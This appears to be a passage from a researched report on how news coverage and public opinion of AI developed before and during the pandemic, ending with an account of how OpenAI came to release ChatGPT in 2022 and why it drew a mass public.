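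The measured rise in AI coverage depends on the baseline year. Comparing 2023 with 2020 may mean measuring from a dip, and will show a larger rise than comparing 2023 with 2018.

Coverage became more critical as it grew, and journalists had started to treat AI as a political subject several years before ChatGPT. In the Austrian sample, which covers all four subjects, about 44% of articles were positive or fairly positive and 17% negative or fairly negative, a ratio close to that in the *New York Times*. But from 2015 on, about half the articles each year mentioned a risk, compared with 39% over the whole period. Chuan and colleagues found that the share of American articles touching on ethics rose from 8% in 2017 to 27% in 2018. Nguyen and Hekman counted 2 articles on the governance of AI in 2012 and 84 in 2019.

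### Deep Blue, Watson, AlphaGo and the rest

A few events put AI on front pages before 2020. None of these studies tracked coverage week by week, so any account of how quickly interest in each event faded, and why, is partly inference.

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997. Fast and Horvitz found "chess" among the keywords most closely tied to AI articles in the New York Times in the late 1990s, but AI's share of the newspaper's coverage did not rise sharply until 2009. IBM had built the machine for chess and retired it after the match, so reporters had no further matches to cover and readers had nothing to try themselves.

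In February 2011 another IBM computer, Watson, beat two champions of the American television quiz *Jeopardy!*. IBM then applied it to medicine. A 2013 article that Fast and Horvitz quote describes a research project at the Cleveland Clinic in which Watson was to help doctors make diagnoses. This work was much less visible to the public than the quiz show, because hospital research moves slowly and few people see it.

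In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, by four games to one. Go has far more possible positions than chess, and many experts had expected such a win to take years longer. The American sample nearly tripled between 2015 and 2016. AlphaGo's win may have contributed, but driverless cars and several other AI stories were also in the news that year. Games alone can't have caused much of the growth. When Nguyen and Hekman used software to sort their articles into 14 groups by vocabulary, the group about games had only 100 articles, or 3% of the total, over a period that includes both Watson and AlphaGo.

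Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in the same month as AlphaGo's win. Tay learned from the people who wrote to it, and within a day users had got it to post racist messages and Microsoft had taken it down. Brantner and Saurwein describe a 2019 study by Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues, which found that international press reports held Twitter users responsible for the failure more than twice as often as they held Microsoft responsible. This made Tay largely a story about how people behave on Twitter, and there was little left to report after the bot was removed.

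Apple put the voice assistant Siri on the iPhone in 2011, and Amazon began selling speakers with its assistant Alexa in 2014. Both reached a large public and stayed in use, but people mostly gave them short commands, such as to set a timer or play a song, and this soon became routine. When Nguyen and Hekman sorted articles into groups, words such as "assistant", "voice" and "bot" fell into a group of 298 articles alongside "phone", "device" and "home", so reporters seem to have covered assistants largely as gadgets.

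The way journalists wrote about AI probably made interest in it more fleeting. Chuan and colleagues judged that 61% of the articles they sampled dealt with a single event or example, and only 27% with AI in a broader context. Such coverage stops when the event is over. Each event also involved a different machine from a different company, so following Deep Blue did little to help a reader understand Tay.

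### How many people had heard of AI

*Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports the broadest of the detailed surveys. Researchers at Google worked with Ipsos to question 10,005 people in eight countries in July 2019. They deliberately did not define AI, and at least 93% of respondents in every country said they had heard of it.

The table shows that share for each country, calculated from the numbers of people reported in the paper. It also shows what people who had heard of AI expected from it in the long term, and how often people's descriptions of their feelings, in their own words, fit two of the researchers' categories.

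| Country | Had heard of AI | Mostly good for society | Mostly bad for society | Feelings: worrying | Feelings: exciting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 94.6% | 18% | 14% | 31% | 17% |
| Canada | 94.9% | 20% | 15% | 33% | 14% |
| United States | 93.7% | 21% | 17% | 30% | 15% |
| South Korea | 99.5% | 23% | 8% | 14% | 6% |
| France | 96.9% | 18% | 14% | 31% | 10% |
| Brazil | 98.5% | 38% | 7% | 21% | 23% |
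| India | 98.1% | 51% | 8% | 9% | 36% |
| Nigeria | 96.7% | 37% | 4% | 11% | 25% |

These awareness figures are probably too high. The survey used online panels, which in Brazil, India and Nigeria lean towards city dwellers. The figures also include people who chose the answer "Heard of AI, but know nothing about it".

Surveys that asked stricter questions found much lower awareness. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, cite a 2017 poll in which nearly half of Americans said they were unfamiliar with AI, and a European Union survey from the same year in which fewer than half of residents had heard, read or seen anything about AI in the previous twelve months. So a large majority of people in rich countries knew the phrase, and perhaps half had come across it recently. Recent exposure is the better measure for comparison with the years after 2022, because almost everyone already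 counted as aware by the looser standard.

In 2016, the Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences, and the polling company Ipsos MORI began a study of public views with a survey of just under 1,000 people, chosen to represent the UK public. Only 9% had heard the term "machine learning", the method behind most modern AI, though the vast majority had heard of or used at least one of its applications, according to Robohub's *Machine learning requires careful stewardship says Royal Society*. Views depended heavily on how the technology was used. Just 22% thought the benefits of military robots that make their own decisions outweighed the risks.

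### Opinion without urgency

Zhang and Dafoe, then at the University of Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI, had the polling firm YouGov survey 2,000 American adults in June 2018. They gave each person a short definition of AI and five examples of its uses, then asked whether they supported developing it. Of those surveyed, 41% supported it, 22% opposed it, 28% took neither side and 10% didn't know.

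Support varied a lot by education and income. It was 57% among college graduates and 29% among people with a high school education or less. Zhang and Dafoe suggested that people whose jobs are most threatened by automation might be less supportive of AI, which is plausible, but their survey did not test it.

In a poll by Northeastern University and Gallup published the same year, 77% of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on how people live and work over the next ten years, and 23% expected a negative one. These figures add up to 100%, so nobody counted as neutral, which probably explains much of why the 77% is so much higher than Zhang and Dafoe's 41%.

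Zhang and Dafoe asked each respondent to judge five of fifteen global risks, which included natural disasters, cyber attacks and weapons of mass destruction. Respondents placed harm from AI among the less likely and less damaging risks for the next ten years.

AI came low on Americans' list of worries in 2018, even though many expected a lot from the technology and many held gloomy views about advanced AI. The survey also covered "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do almost every economically relevant task better than the typical person. The median respondent gave it a 54% chance of arriving by 2028. On its effects, 34% thought it would be bad for humanity, including the 12% who chose "extremely bad", an answer that mentioned possible human extinction. Only 26% thought it would be good.

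These answers may be consistent if people expected the damage to come well after 2028, a possibility Zhang and Dafoe raised. People may also have never thought about the question before and picked a number near the middle of the scale. For the list of global risks, Zhang and Dafoe warned against taking people's probabilities literally.

Opinion was warmer in some other parts of the world. In Kelley and colleagues' survey of eight countries, the most common view, chosen by 41%, was that AI could be good or bad for society depending on what happens. But half of Indians who had heard of AI expected it to be mostly good, compared with about a fifth of Americans. Kelley and colleagues warned that members of Indian panels are especially likely to give the answer they think the pollster wants. In *Public Opinion Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang (2021) reports a similar pattern in the 2019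 World Risk Poll, which covered more than 150,000 people in 142 countries. Overall, 41% thought AI would mostly help people in their country and 30% thought it would mostly harm them, but in East Asia the split was 59% to 11%.

### What people pictured

*Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) reports a 2018 survey in which members of the British public were asked to explain AI. According to Zhang's summary, 42% described computers doing things that resemble human thinking and 25% mentioned robots. Kelley and colleagues' eight-country survey produced similar descriptions. One Australian could think only of chess programs but guessed that technology companies must be using AI somehow. When respondents were asked about their feelings towards AI, 24% of answers referred to the future, advanced technology or science fiction.

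People mostly got these ideas second-hand. In the eight countries, 45% of those who had heard of AI said they had learned about it in the past year from social media, 42% from television reports and 40% from films or television shows. Only 13% said they had learned about it by using a product that contained it.

Many people had used AI without knowing it. Zhang and Dafoe asked some of their respondents which of ten technologies used AI. All ten use AI or machine learning. Majorities picked social robots (64%), virtual assistants (63%), driverless cars (56%), smart speakers (55%) and autonomous drones (54%). Most did not pick Google Search, Google Translate, Facebook's photo tagging, or recommendations from Netflix and Amazon. Zhang and Dafoe's analysis confirmed that some respondents were not paying attention, so the true percentages may be somewhat higher.

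Zhang attributes part of this to the "AI effect", people's tendency to stop regarding something as AI once it works and becomes ordinary. That fits Google Search well but not virtual assistants, which were just as ordinary by 2018 and which most people still called AI. A simpler explanation is that people expected AI to behave like a person, and assistants had names and voices while a search engine returned a list of links.

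If so, a program that could hold a real conversation was well placed to become the public's idea of AI. By 2026, chatbots were one of the first things Americans thought of when they heard the term "AI". Chatbots were already common in 2018 and 2019, but they had not yet become the public's idea of AI.

### Why earlier chatbots did not do it

In April 2016 Facebook let outside developers build bots inside Messenger, its chat app, which had about 900 million users. A customer could order flowers or get the day's headlines by sending a message. About a year later, developers had built around 100,000 bots.

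Messenger bots could reach many people, but most were limited by their scripts and menus. A designer listed the things the bot could do, and the software tried to match each message to an item on the list. If nothing matched, the bot apologized or showed the menu again. Ordering flowers this way was often slower than using a web page with pictures. People also had no reason to experiment, because a florist's bot could not help with homework or write a poem.

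Each business also built its bot for its own customers, so someone who used a florist's bot and an airline's bot had little reason to connect the two or to think about AI at all.

Microsoft launched XiaoIce in China in 2014 as a companion chatbot with the character of a young woman, and it attracted a huge audience on Chinese social apps. It took many of its replies from a large store of human conversations. People were evidently willing to chat with a program for pleasure before large language models worked well, which suggests that weak technology was not the only reason earlier chatbots failed.

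But XiaoIce spoke Chinese, on services that few people in Europe or North America used. Microsoft tried something similar in the United States with Tay, which failed within a day. Its more cautious successor, Zo, avoided subjects such as politics and never attracted much notice, and Microsoft closed it in 2019. Tay was therefore the best-known chatbot of this kind for most people in the West. Replika, an American companion app, was a niche product before it grew in 2020.

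In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of writing for several paragraphs, often convincingly. OpenAI at first held back the full version because it feared misuse, and people generally had to run code to use the smaller versions. GPT-2 was also poor at conversation because it only continued whatever text it was given. Before 2020 no large Western company offered the public a free chatbot that would attempt almost any request.

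## AI and chatbots during the pandemic

According to the few counts that exist, newspapers published fewer articles about AI when COVID-19 arrived in 2020, and the number had mostly recovered by mid-2021. Some chatbots gained users over the same period, and OpenAI gave selected developers access to GPT-3. People have since argued that the pandemic caused the boom in generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other material), but the evidence is limited because few researchers measured attention to AI at the time.

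### AI in the news while COVID-19 dominated

COVID-19 took up much of the news in 2020. *Quantifying Online News Media Coverage of the COVID-19 Pandemic* reports that 25.3% of almost 4.5 million online articles from January to October 2020 were about COVID-19, judging by keywords in their titles and descriptions. At the peak in late March, 80% of The Economist's articles mentioned the virus, according to the magazine's *The biggest story ever?* (2020), though a mention is a looser standard than the keyword test. Media Cloud's *2020*, a review of more than 27 million US stories, lists the pandemic, the presidential election and the protests over the killing of George Floyd as the year's dominant subjects.

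The most detailed data on AI coverage come from Germany, and they are counts of articles, not shares of all news. For *Everything, but hardly any science fiction*, Kieslich, Došenović and Marcinkowski (2022) searched the country's most widely read print and online outlets for articles with "AI" or "artificial intelligence" in the title or introduction. After removing duplicates, they had 4,968 articles from 2018 to 2021. The table gives their quarterly counts around the start of the pandemic.

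| Quarter | National media | Regional media | Specialist media | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct–Dec 2019 | 155 | 144 | 69 | 368 |
| Jan–Mar 2020 | 167 | 109 | 82 | 358 |
| Apr–Jun 2020 | 100 | 58 | 67 | 225 |
| Jul–Sep 2020 | 114 | 74 | 73 | 261 |
| Oct–Dec 2020 | 123 | 47 | 61 | 231 |
| Jan–Mar 2021 | 126 | 79 | 50 | 255 |
| Apr–Jun 2021 | 180 | 129 | 64 | 373 |

Between the first and second quarters of 2020, the total number of articles about AI fell by 37%. Regional newspapers cut back most, from 216 articles in early 2019 to 47 at the end of 2020. Kieslich and colleagues note that this mainly affects people who don't look for news about AI, since those who do can still find it in national and specialist outlets. The national count also dropped by 40% in a single quarter, so their description of national outlets as giving AI a similar amount of space throughout seems generous.

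Extra stories about the virus could lower AI's share of coverage, but not the number of AI articles. That number may have fallen because newspapers shrank during lockdown and covered every subject less. Coverage recovered in spring 2021, when the European Commission proposed the AI Act, the European Union's law on AI, so politics probably brought some of it back.

The same research project, at the Center for Advanced Internet Studies (CAIS) in Germany, also follows 34 outlets, counting any article that names AI in its title, subheading or first paragraph (CAIS, *MeMo:KI*). The monthly average was 108 articles in 2020, 122 in 2021 and 113 in 2022, according to *Veröffentlichte Artikel über Künstliche Intelligenz* (2024) from Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education (bpb). German press interest in AI therefore did not grow steadily through the pandemic and into 2022.

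Coverage in English-language newspapers followed a similar path but began to decline earlier. Future Jobs Canada, a University of Toronto project, counted articles about AI and data science in the Factiva archive. Coverage grew rapidly until 2018, slowed in 2019 and fell further during the pandemic, and Canadian newspapers had begun to recover by May 2021. Nguyen and Hekman also found a peak in 2018 in four English-language outlets, but in Germany there was more AI news in 2019 than in 2018. Future Jobs Canada attributed the fall to companies having fewer innovations to report. It seems likelier that newspapers gave the space and reporters to the virus instead, though the article counts aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

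Searches and social media don't show a surge of interest in AI during the pandemic either. *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter* (2023) found that the weekly number of AI-related tweets in a random sample stayed about level until December 2022, as did Google searches for AI, although the later spike would hide any small change in searches. Words distinctive of the earlier tweets included "data", "datascience" and "bigdata", which suggests that the people tweeting about AI were largely people who worked with it.

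Conspiracy theories about AI became more common on French-language Facebook, where they made up about 9% of discussion of AI from 2020 to 2022. One post claimed that the "19" in COVID-19 stood for the letters A and I.

### The exam-grading protests

In August 2020, teenagers in Britain protested in the streets against an algorithm used to set their exam grades. The government had cancelled that summer's exams, including A-levels, which decide university places in England, so the exam regulator, Ofqual, had to produce grades without them.

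Teachers sent in a predicted grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject from strongest to weakest. Ofqual then took each school's grades in the subject from the previous three years, adjusted them for how well the new pupils had done in earlier exams, and gave out a similar spread of grades in rank order. If a tenth of a school's past chemistry pupils had got an A or better, the top two in a new class of 20 with similar ability could expect an A, even if the teacher had predicted one for five pupils. For very small classes, Ofqual relied on the teachers' predictions, which tended to be generous, and private schools had more such classes.

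Results came out on 13 August, and nearly 40% of grades were lower than teachers had predicted. Pupils protested outside the Department for Education in London, chanting obscenities at the algorithm. On 17 August the government gave in and let pupils keep their teacher's grade if it was higher. Scotland had reversed its own grade adjustments the week before. Boris Johnson, the prime minister, later blamed a "mutant algorithm".

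Ofqual's grading formula gave many people their first direct experience of a computer calculation deciding something important about them, whereas Deep Blue and AlphaGo had only beaten other people at games. The formula was not AI in the modern sense, since it didn't learn from data and someone could have worked it out in a spreadsheet. The protests ended quickly because the government resolved the grievance within four days.

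Studies of AI news can easily miss the exam grades episode. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) describes a search of 60,000 English-language news sources and more than 500,000 blogs for articles published in 2020 about the ethics of AI. The search found only 3,047, a fifth of them about facial recognition. The report's summary lists the five events that drew the most attention, including Google's dismissal of its ethics researcher Timnit Gebru and the Vatican's plan for AI ethics, but not the exam grades. The grades may be missing partly because British reporters mostly wrote about an "algorithm", and a search for AI would not have found those stories.

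### Companions, therapy and health information

Half a million people downloaded Replika, an American companion app, in April 2020, at the height of the first lockdowns. It was the app's largest monthly gain since its launch three years earlier, and traffic nearly doubled. By early May, more than seven million people had downloaded it, including those who tried it only once, according to Lever (2020) in *Getting by in the pandemic with help from (virtual) friends*, a report for Agence France-Presse. Regular users numbered in the hundreds of thousands and each sent about 70 messages a day on average.

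Replika users designed and named an avatar, then chatted with it by text or paid $8 a month to talk to it aloud. The app's designers wanted it to be supportive, in the manner of the therapist Carl Rogers, and during the pandemic they added conversations about COVID-19. Elizabeth Francola, a 32-year-old in Houston who had just split up with her boyfriend, created a virtual boyfriend called Micah and said it was nice to have someone to talk to in the morning. Eugenia Kuyda, Replika's co-founder, said that 80% of the users the company surveyed felt better after conversations with the app. That figure is probably too high, because people who dislike an app tend to stop using it before anyone surveys them.

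Replika resembled today's chatbots more than most of its rivals did. It used an OpenAI language model trained on very large amounts of text, so it could respond to messages its designers had not anticipated. It also repeated itself and sometimes produced nonsense. The company marketed it as a friend, and few people would have thought to use it for practical tasks such as fixing a spreadsheet or explaining a tax form.

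Woebot was a chatbot based on cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and question unhelpful thoughts. Writers and psychologists prepared its lines in advance, and software chose among them according to what the user typed or which button they pressed. Lever reports that its use also increased as the company redesigned it for people anxious about the virus, but gives no figures.

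Governments and health agencies used even simpler systems. In March 2020 the WHO opened an information service on WhatsApp. Users sent a greeting, received a numbered menu and replied with a number to read the latest case figures, advice on protection or corrections to common myths. The British and Indian governments opened similar WhatsApp services the same month. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention added a symptom checker to its website. It asked a fixed series of questions about age and symptoms, then gave advice, such as to stay at home or call a doctor.

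Millions of people used these services, and their rigid design was an advantage for public health. Officials could approve every sentence in advance, and the bot could not make up a cure. If the official advice changed, staff edited the text. But someone whose question was not on the menu, such as whether to visit a grandmother who had already had the virus, was shown the menu again. Later chatbots that run on large language models will usually try to answer such a question, but the answer may be wrong.

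The information bots reached far more people than Replika did, but they probably did little to shape the public's idea of AI. Using one felt like pressing keys on a telephone helpline, and users were mainly interested in the information. Replika's users knew they were talking to an AI, but there were not many of them.

### Whether people warmed to AI

Fear of infection might make a machine more appealing than a stranger, as with a driverless taxi. Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 and public support for autonomous technologies*, tested whether this changed opinion in the United States. They asked about four uses of AI in a national election survey in 2018 and repeated the questions in 2020. Each wave had its own representative sample of 1,000 adults, surveyed both before and after the November election. People rated their support for each technology from 1 (very unsupportive)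 to 4 (very supportive).

The researchers preregistered the study, publishing their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance. They registered opposite hypotheses about self-driving cars and autonomous surgery, that support would rise and that it would not, and did the same for the military uses. Preregistration therefore didn't commit them to a prediction, but it did make it harder for them to choose convenient comparisons after seeing the data.

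| Technology | Supportive, 2018 | Supportive, 2020 | Average score, 2018 | Average score, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars | 47.7% | 49.9% | 2.35 | 2.41 |
| Autonomous surgery | 45.3% | 38.1% | 2.48 | 2.37 |
| Autonomous cyber defence | 57.6% | 47.3% | 2.56 | 2.36 |
| Autonomous weapons | 40.7% | 31% | 2.20 | 2.03 |

Support for cars rose by about two points, which could easily be due to chance with samples of this size. Support for surgery fell by seven points, and support for each of the two military uses fell by about ten.

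Surgery was the exception. In 2020, people who knew someone who had died of COVID-19 gave it an average score of 2.51, against 2.35 for everyone else, and the difference remained after Horowitz and colleagues controlled for education, income, party and other characteristics. They suggested that these people might want to protect health workers or themselves from infection. The average for the whole public had been 2.48 in 2018, however, so it would be more accurate to say that this group's support didn't fall than that the pandemic raised it. The averages also imply that the group was small, somewhere between 6% and 19% of the sample.

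Two surveys can't show that the pandemic caused the declines, because support may have been falling already. Horowitz and colleagues argued that the technology did not change conspicuously between the surveys, which rules out one alternative explanation but not a longer trend. They guessed that the pandemic made people more cautious about technological solutions in general. However, the surveys are quite strong evidence against a large pandemic boost to support for these four technologies.

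Using some of the same data, Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues (2023) found in *Adopting AI* that people who said they had more knowledge or experience of AI were more supportive of every use except weapons. People who already used ride-hailing apps were also more positive about self-driving cars, perhaps because they were used to letting someone else drive.

In *Social Companion Robots to Reduce Isolation*, Ghafurian, Ellard and Dautenhahn (2021) found a more favourable response to social companion robots. They surveyed 102 people in Canada in May and June 2020 and another 132 in January 2021, all through Amazon Mechanical Turk. They asked whether COVID-19 had changed people's perception of social robots as companions, and how likely they were to buy one if it was affordable.

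People whose lives the pandemic had changed, for better or worse, reported a larger change in perception than people whose lives had stayed the same. So did people with a relative over 80 who lived alone or in a care home. People who reported more change and people who were lonelier said they were more likely to buy a robot. One participant wrote that they had never understood what long isolation felt like. The two surveys gave similar results.

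The answers have a serious weakness because the scale, which ran from "Not Changed at All" to "Completely Changed", recorded how much someone's view had changed but not in which direction. Ghafurian and colleagues reasonably read the change as positive because it was associated with willingness to buy a robot and because of the comments people wrote, but the ratings alone don't show this. They also acknowledged that they had no measurements from before the pandemic, and people are bad at remembering what they used to think. A question that names COVID-19 as the cause may also prompt people to report an effect.

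These differences in design could explain the whole disagreement. Horowitz and colleagues asked separate samples the same question two years apart without mentioning the virus, while Ghafurian and colleagues asked people to judge their own change. The Canadian participants also did small online tasks for money and were probably more comfortable with technology than the average adult. But both results could be right, because spending two months alone gives someone a reason to want company from a machine but no new reason to want one to perform surgery on them or fire a missile.

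The companion robot study also gives an early sign of what people would want from a chatbot. Playing games and chatting were among the most popular tasks. When participants chose which qualities mattered in a robot, "not making mistakes" came last, well behind recognising its owner and showing emotion. Several asked for natural conversation, and one wanted it without the misunderstandings they had with Alexa.

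In Germany, about three-quarters of internet users surveyed in May and June 2020 approved of using AI to find COVID-19 drugs or detect outbreaks, according to CAIS's *Artificial intelligence in the fight against the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020). Only about a quarter approved of using it to calculate patients' chances of survival, and about a fifth approved of using it to recommend who should get treatment first. When the question named no particular use, 36% supported AI in healthcare.

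CAIS concluded that people could be expected to accept AI more readily in times of distress, and its *Just on Corona question* (2020) reported in July that public attitudes towards AI were still improving. The surveys had only begun in May, so they had no pre-pandemic data for comparison. People may be more willing to approve of using AI to find a drug than of "AI in healthcare", whether or not there is a pandemic.

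### GPT-3's reception

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 in May 2020, and in July it began letting selected people try the model in a private test. Excitement spread after they posted their results on Twitter. The developer and artist Arram Sabeti wrote that using GPT-3 "feels like seeing the future". MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless* presented his comment as typical of the reaction on social media.

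Developers soon used GPT-3 to write essays, produce designs and power a search engine. The developer Mckay Wrigley spent three hours building Learn From Anyone, an app that simulated conversations with historical figures, according to Tech Brew's *GPT-3 Generates Hype in Closed Beta* (2020). People were turning GPT-3 into a chatbot within weeks of getting access. Another developer, Kevin Lacker, gave it a version of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Many of its answers were impressive, but one was that a pencil is heavier than a toaster.

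Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the hype about GPT-3 was "way too much". Executives at Tesla and Facebook raised concerns about bias and about what would happen when such models learned from text that earlier models had written.

The press gave GPT-3 far more attention than advances in language processing usually got, and coverage extended beyond technology magazines. In September 2020, the *Guardian* published an opinion essay that its editors had assembled from eight GPT-3 drafts. Its message was that robots come in peace. Such stories showed people what GPT-3 could write, but very few readers could try it themselves.

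It is hard to say how many people noticed, because Pew did not ask how much people had heard of AI until later. Searches and tweets show no sign of a large, lasting response, and the German counts stayed well below their 2019 level for the rest of 2020.

OpenAI's restrictions limited GPT-3's audience, since people had to apply for access and wait, and OpenAI decided which products built on it could go live. Some members of the public used GPT-3 through other companies' products, such as AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that offered it to paying players from July 2020. Many of these users may not have known the model's name.

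In November 2021 OpenAI dropped the waiting list for GPT-3, so people in supported countries could sign up immediately. GPT-3 remained a paid service for developers, with a plain text box for testing prompts, and users still needed some skill in wording prompts to get good results.

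## How consumer chatbots reached a mass public

At the start of 2022, few people outside the software business had a reason to try GPT-3. Over the next eleven months, companies released new AI systems, most of them for making pictures. Then OpenAI put ChatGPT on a web page, and within weeks people who had never followed AI were using it for homework and recipes.

### The releases before ChatGPT

OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions, on 6 April 2022. At first only a small group of artists, researchers and other testers could use it. In July OpenAI began inviting a million people from its waiting list, and in late September it dropped the list. Until then most people saw DALL-E 2 only through the pictures that testers posted. Many instead tried DALL-E mini (later renamed Craiyon), a free imitation that anyone could use on a web page. It produced grids of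 smeared, misshapen images, which people shared widely as jokes in June.

In June 2022 the *Washington Post* reported that Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, believed the company's conversational model LaMDA was sentient. He had been testing whether LaMDA produced hateful language. Google put him on leave, then dismissed him in July, calling his claims unfounded. News outlets around the world covered the story, but only Google employees could use LaMDA, so readers had to judge it from a transcript that Lemoine had edited. In August Google let people who joined a waiting list try a few limited demonstrations of LaMDA.

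Midjourney, another picture generator, opened to the public in July through the chat service Discord. New users got a small number of free images and then had to pay. In late August Jason Allen won a prize at the Colorado State Fair for a picture he had made with Midjourney, and national newspapers covered the argument about whether he deserved it.

Meta released the chatbot BlenderBot 3 on 5 August, free on the web to adults in the United States. Reporters soon got it to criticise Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and to repeat conspiracy theories, but their coverage mostly stopped after a few days.

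On 22 August Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a picture generator that anyone could download and run on a good gaming computer. Many other developers built it into their own products. Illustrators objected that its developers had trained it on artists' work without permission.

Meta tried again on 15 November with Galactica, a language model for scientists that anyone could use on a website. Scientists quickly posted examples of it inventing references and writing confident nonsense, and Meta took the demo down after three days.

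*Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter* counted English-language tweets that named each tool up to 26 March 2023, excluding retweets and tweets from accounts that looked like bots. The table adds daily averages calculated from those counts and includes two later releases for comparison.

| Tool | Counted from | English tweets | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 11 June 2020 | 237,190 | 230 |
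| Midjourney | 21 March 2022 | 350,419 | 940 |
| Craiyon | 21 April 2022 | 34,465 | 100 |
| DALL-E 2 | 20 July 2022 | 105,270 | 420 |
| Stable Diffusion | 22 August 2022 | 230,264 | 1,060 |
| ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | 1,751,065 | 14,970 |
| Bing Chat | 22 February 2023 | 12,285 | 370 |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 245,174 | 18,860 |

ChatGPT's daily average of tweets was about 14 times Stable Diffusion's and 64 times GPT-3's. The gap with the picture generators was probably wider at the time, because their averages include the months after ChatGPT's launch, when people talked more about all generative AI. DALL-E 2's figure is too low, since another 139,103 tweets said only "DALL-E". The picture generators had a following before November 2022, but it was too small, or too separate from what people called "AI", to raise the number of general tweets and searches about AI, which stayed level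 until December.

The pattern was similar in other languages. Murayama, Miyazaki and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception*, collected 6.9 million tweets about generative AI in 14 languages, from June 2020 to 2 May 2023. About 4.4 million named ChatGPT, more than twice as many as named the five image generators combined. Their release dates for the image generators look misaligned, and because they discarded tweets posted before each tool's release, their Midjourney count may leave out its first months. Relative to the usual volume of tweets in each language, people tweeted about these tools most in Chinese, at 1.67 times the English rate, and least in Korean, at 0.07 times the English rate. China blocks Twitter, so people who tweet in Chinese are an unusual group.

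To explain why tweets about chatbots were more negative, Murayama and colleagues suggested that people interested in technology wrote most of the tweets about picture generators, while ChatGPT reached the general public. They did not test this idea, but the English tweets offer some support. When researchers sorted users by the job on their profile, 29 of 30 common occupations, including lawyers, teachers and salespeople, were more prominent in tweets about generative AI than on Twitter generally. However, that result does not separate chatbots from the other tools.

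### How OpenAI came to release ChatGPT

The OpenAI staff who built ChatGPT have given several accounts of its release, which mostly agree on the order of events. In early 2022 a team began building a chatbot to improve the company's language models, since people's replies would show when the model had gone wrong. *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023), a Fortune article, reports that the first testers did not take to it as OpenAI had hoped. According to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, they weren't sure what to talk to it about.

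OpenAI then shelved the general chatbot and worked on expert chatbots for particular professions. It lacked the data to train them properly, and they didn't catch on inside the company either. Brockman said of the general chatbot in a Forbes interview, "None of us were like, 'This is really useful'" (quoted in Willison (2025)).

OpenAI changed its mind in mid-November, when co-founder John Schulman made the final decision to launch, according to The Verge (2024). The team worked through Thanksgiving to get ready. On 30 November Sam Altman tweeted a link to ChatGPT, calling it an early demo with many limitations. OpenAI described it as a "research preview".

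Some employees who weren't involved, including people who worked on safety, did not notice the launch. Others set up a betting pool on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. One employee quoted by Willison said the highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT reached a million users in five days.

Altman later said he would have expected about a tenth of the hype, which is consistent with the betting pool. Other staff members were also surprised, including four whom Heaven (2023) interviewed for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* in MIT Technology Review. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, said of the chatbot's popularity, "honestly, we don't understand."

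Accounts differ on how much the early testers liked ChatGPT. Schulman told Heaven that their impressions were positive, and Liam Fedus, a scientist who worked on ChatGPT, said the private test had given the team confidence. But in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, from 2026, Brockman said OpenAI had about 200 testers and had to pay them to use the chatbot. Both accounts could be true. Fedus told The Verge that roughly 10% of the early group used it every day, and two of them, both company founders, reportedly kept it open for 12 to 16 hours a day. So a few testers loved ChatGPT while most were indifferent, and someone who looked only at the average would have expected a modest launch.

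The accounts also disagree on why OpenAI changed its mind. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, told Heaven that the company wanted public feedback to help it fix the model's flaws. Forbes linked the reversal to the excitement over tools such as Stable Diffusion. If that is right, picture generators did contribute to ChatGPT's success, though not by drawing in its users. Kahn raised the possibility that OpenAI wanted attention while it was raising money, but the company said the timing was a coincidence.

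Almost four years after ChatGPT's launch, Brockman told Stratechery that he had seen it as a rehearsal to get the servers ready for GPT-4, a much stronger model that had finished training in August. That is plausible, but in January 2023, two months after the launch, he described it as a last-ditch attempt by people who weren't sure it would work. The earlier account makes the launch sound less deliberate, and it is probably more reliable because he gave it closer to the event.

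Brockman said that nearly every system broke and that the login page was the main bottleneck for a while. According to Forbes' *The AI Era Begins Right Now*, OpenAI moved some of the load to the supercomputer it used for training, but the servers still turned people away.

### What was different from GPT-3

OpenAI made ChatGPT by further training a model from the GPT-3.5 family, using much the same human feedback method as for InstructGPT and some added examples of conversation. According to Leike, the same basic models had been available to developers for almost a year before ChatGPT came out. His account is more exact than the frequent description of ChatGPT as two-year-old technology, which counts from the release of GPT-3 in 2020.

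People usually say that consumer chatbots reached a mass public because they were free, had no waiting list, used a conversational format, gave better answers, and produced results that were easy to share as screenshots. The evidence for these explanations is very uneven.

Free, open access can't by itself explain ChatGPT's popularity. ChatGPT was free during its research preview, and anyone with an account could use it. But OpenAI had dropped GPT-3's waiting list a year earlier and gave new accounts a small free credit, so people could already try GPT-3 for free. BlenderBot 3 was also free and open to any American adult. A charge or a waiting list would presumably have kept many people away from ChatGPT, but nobody has tested how many.

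In experiments, people preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's. This can't show that better answers made ChatGPT popular, because developers had been able to use InstructGPT since January 2022 without the public noticing. Schulman also told Heaven that ChatGPT did not differ much from the earlier models on standard tests of ability.

The team attributed ChatGPT's success largely to its conversational format. Schulman said it was easier to use and better at working out what people wanted, and that people could get there by going back and forth with it. Fedus said the added examples of conversation had a big effect. They knew the models well, but they were explaining in hindsight a success they had not predicted.

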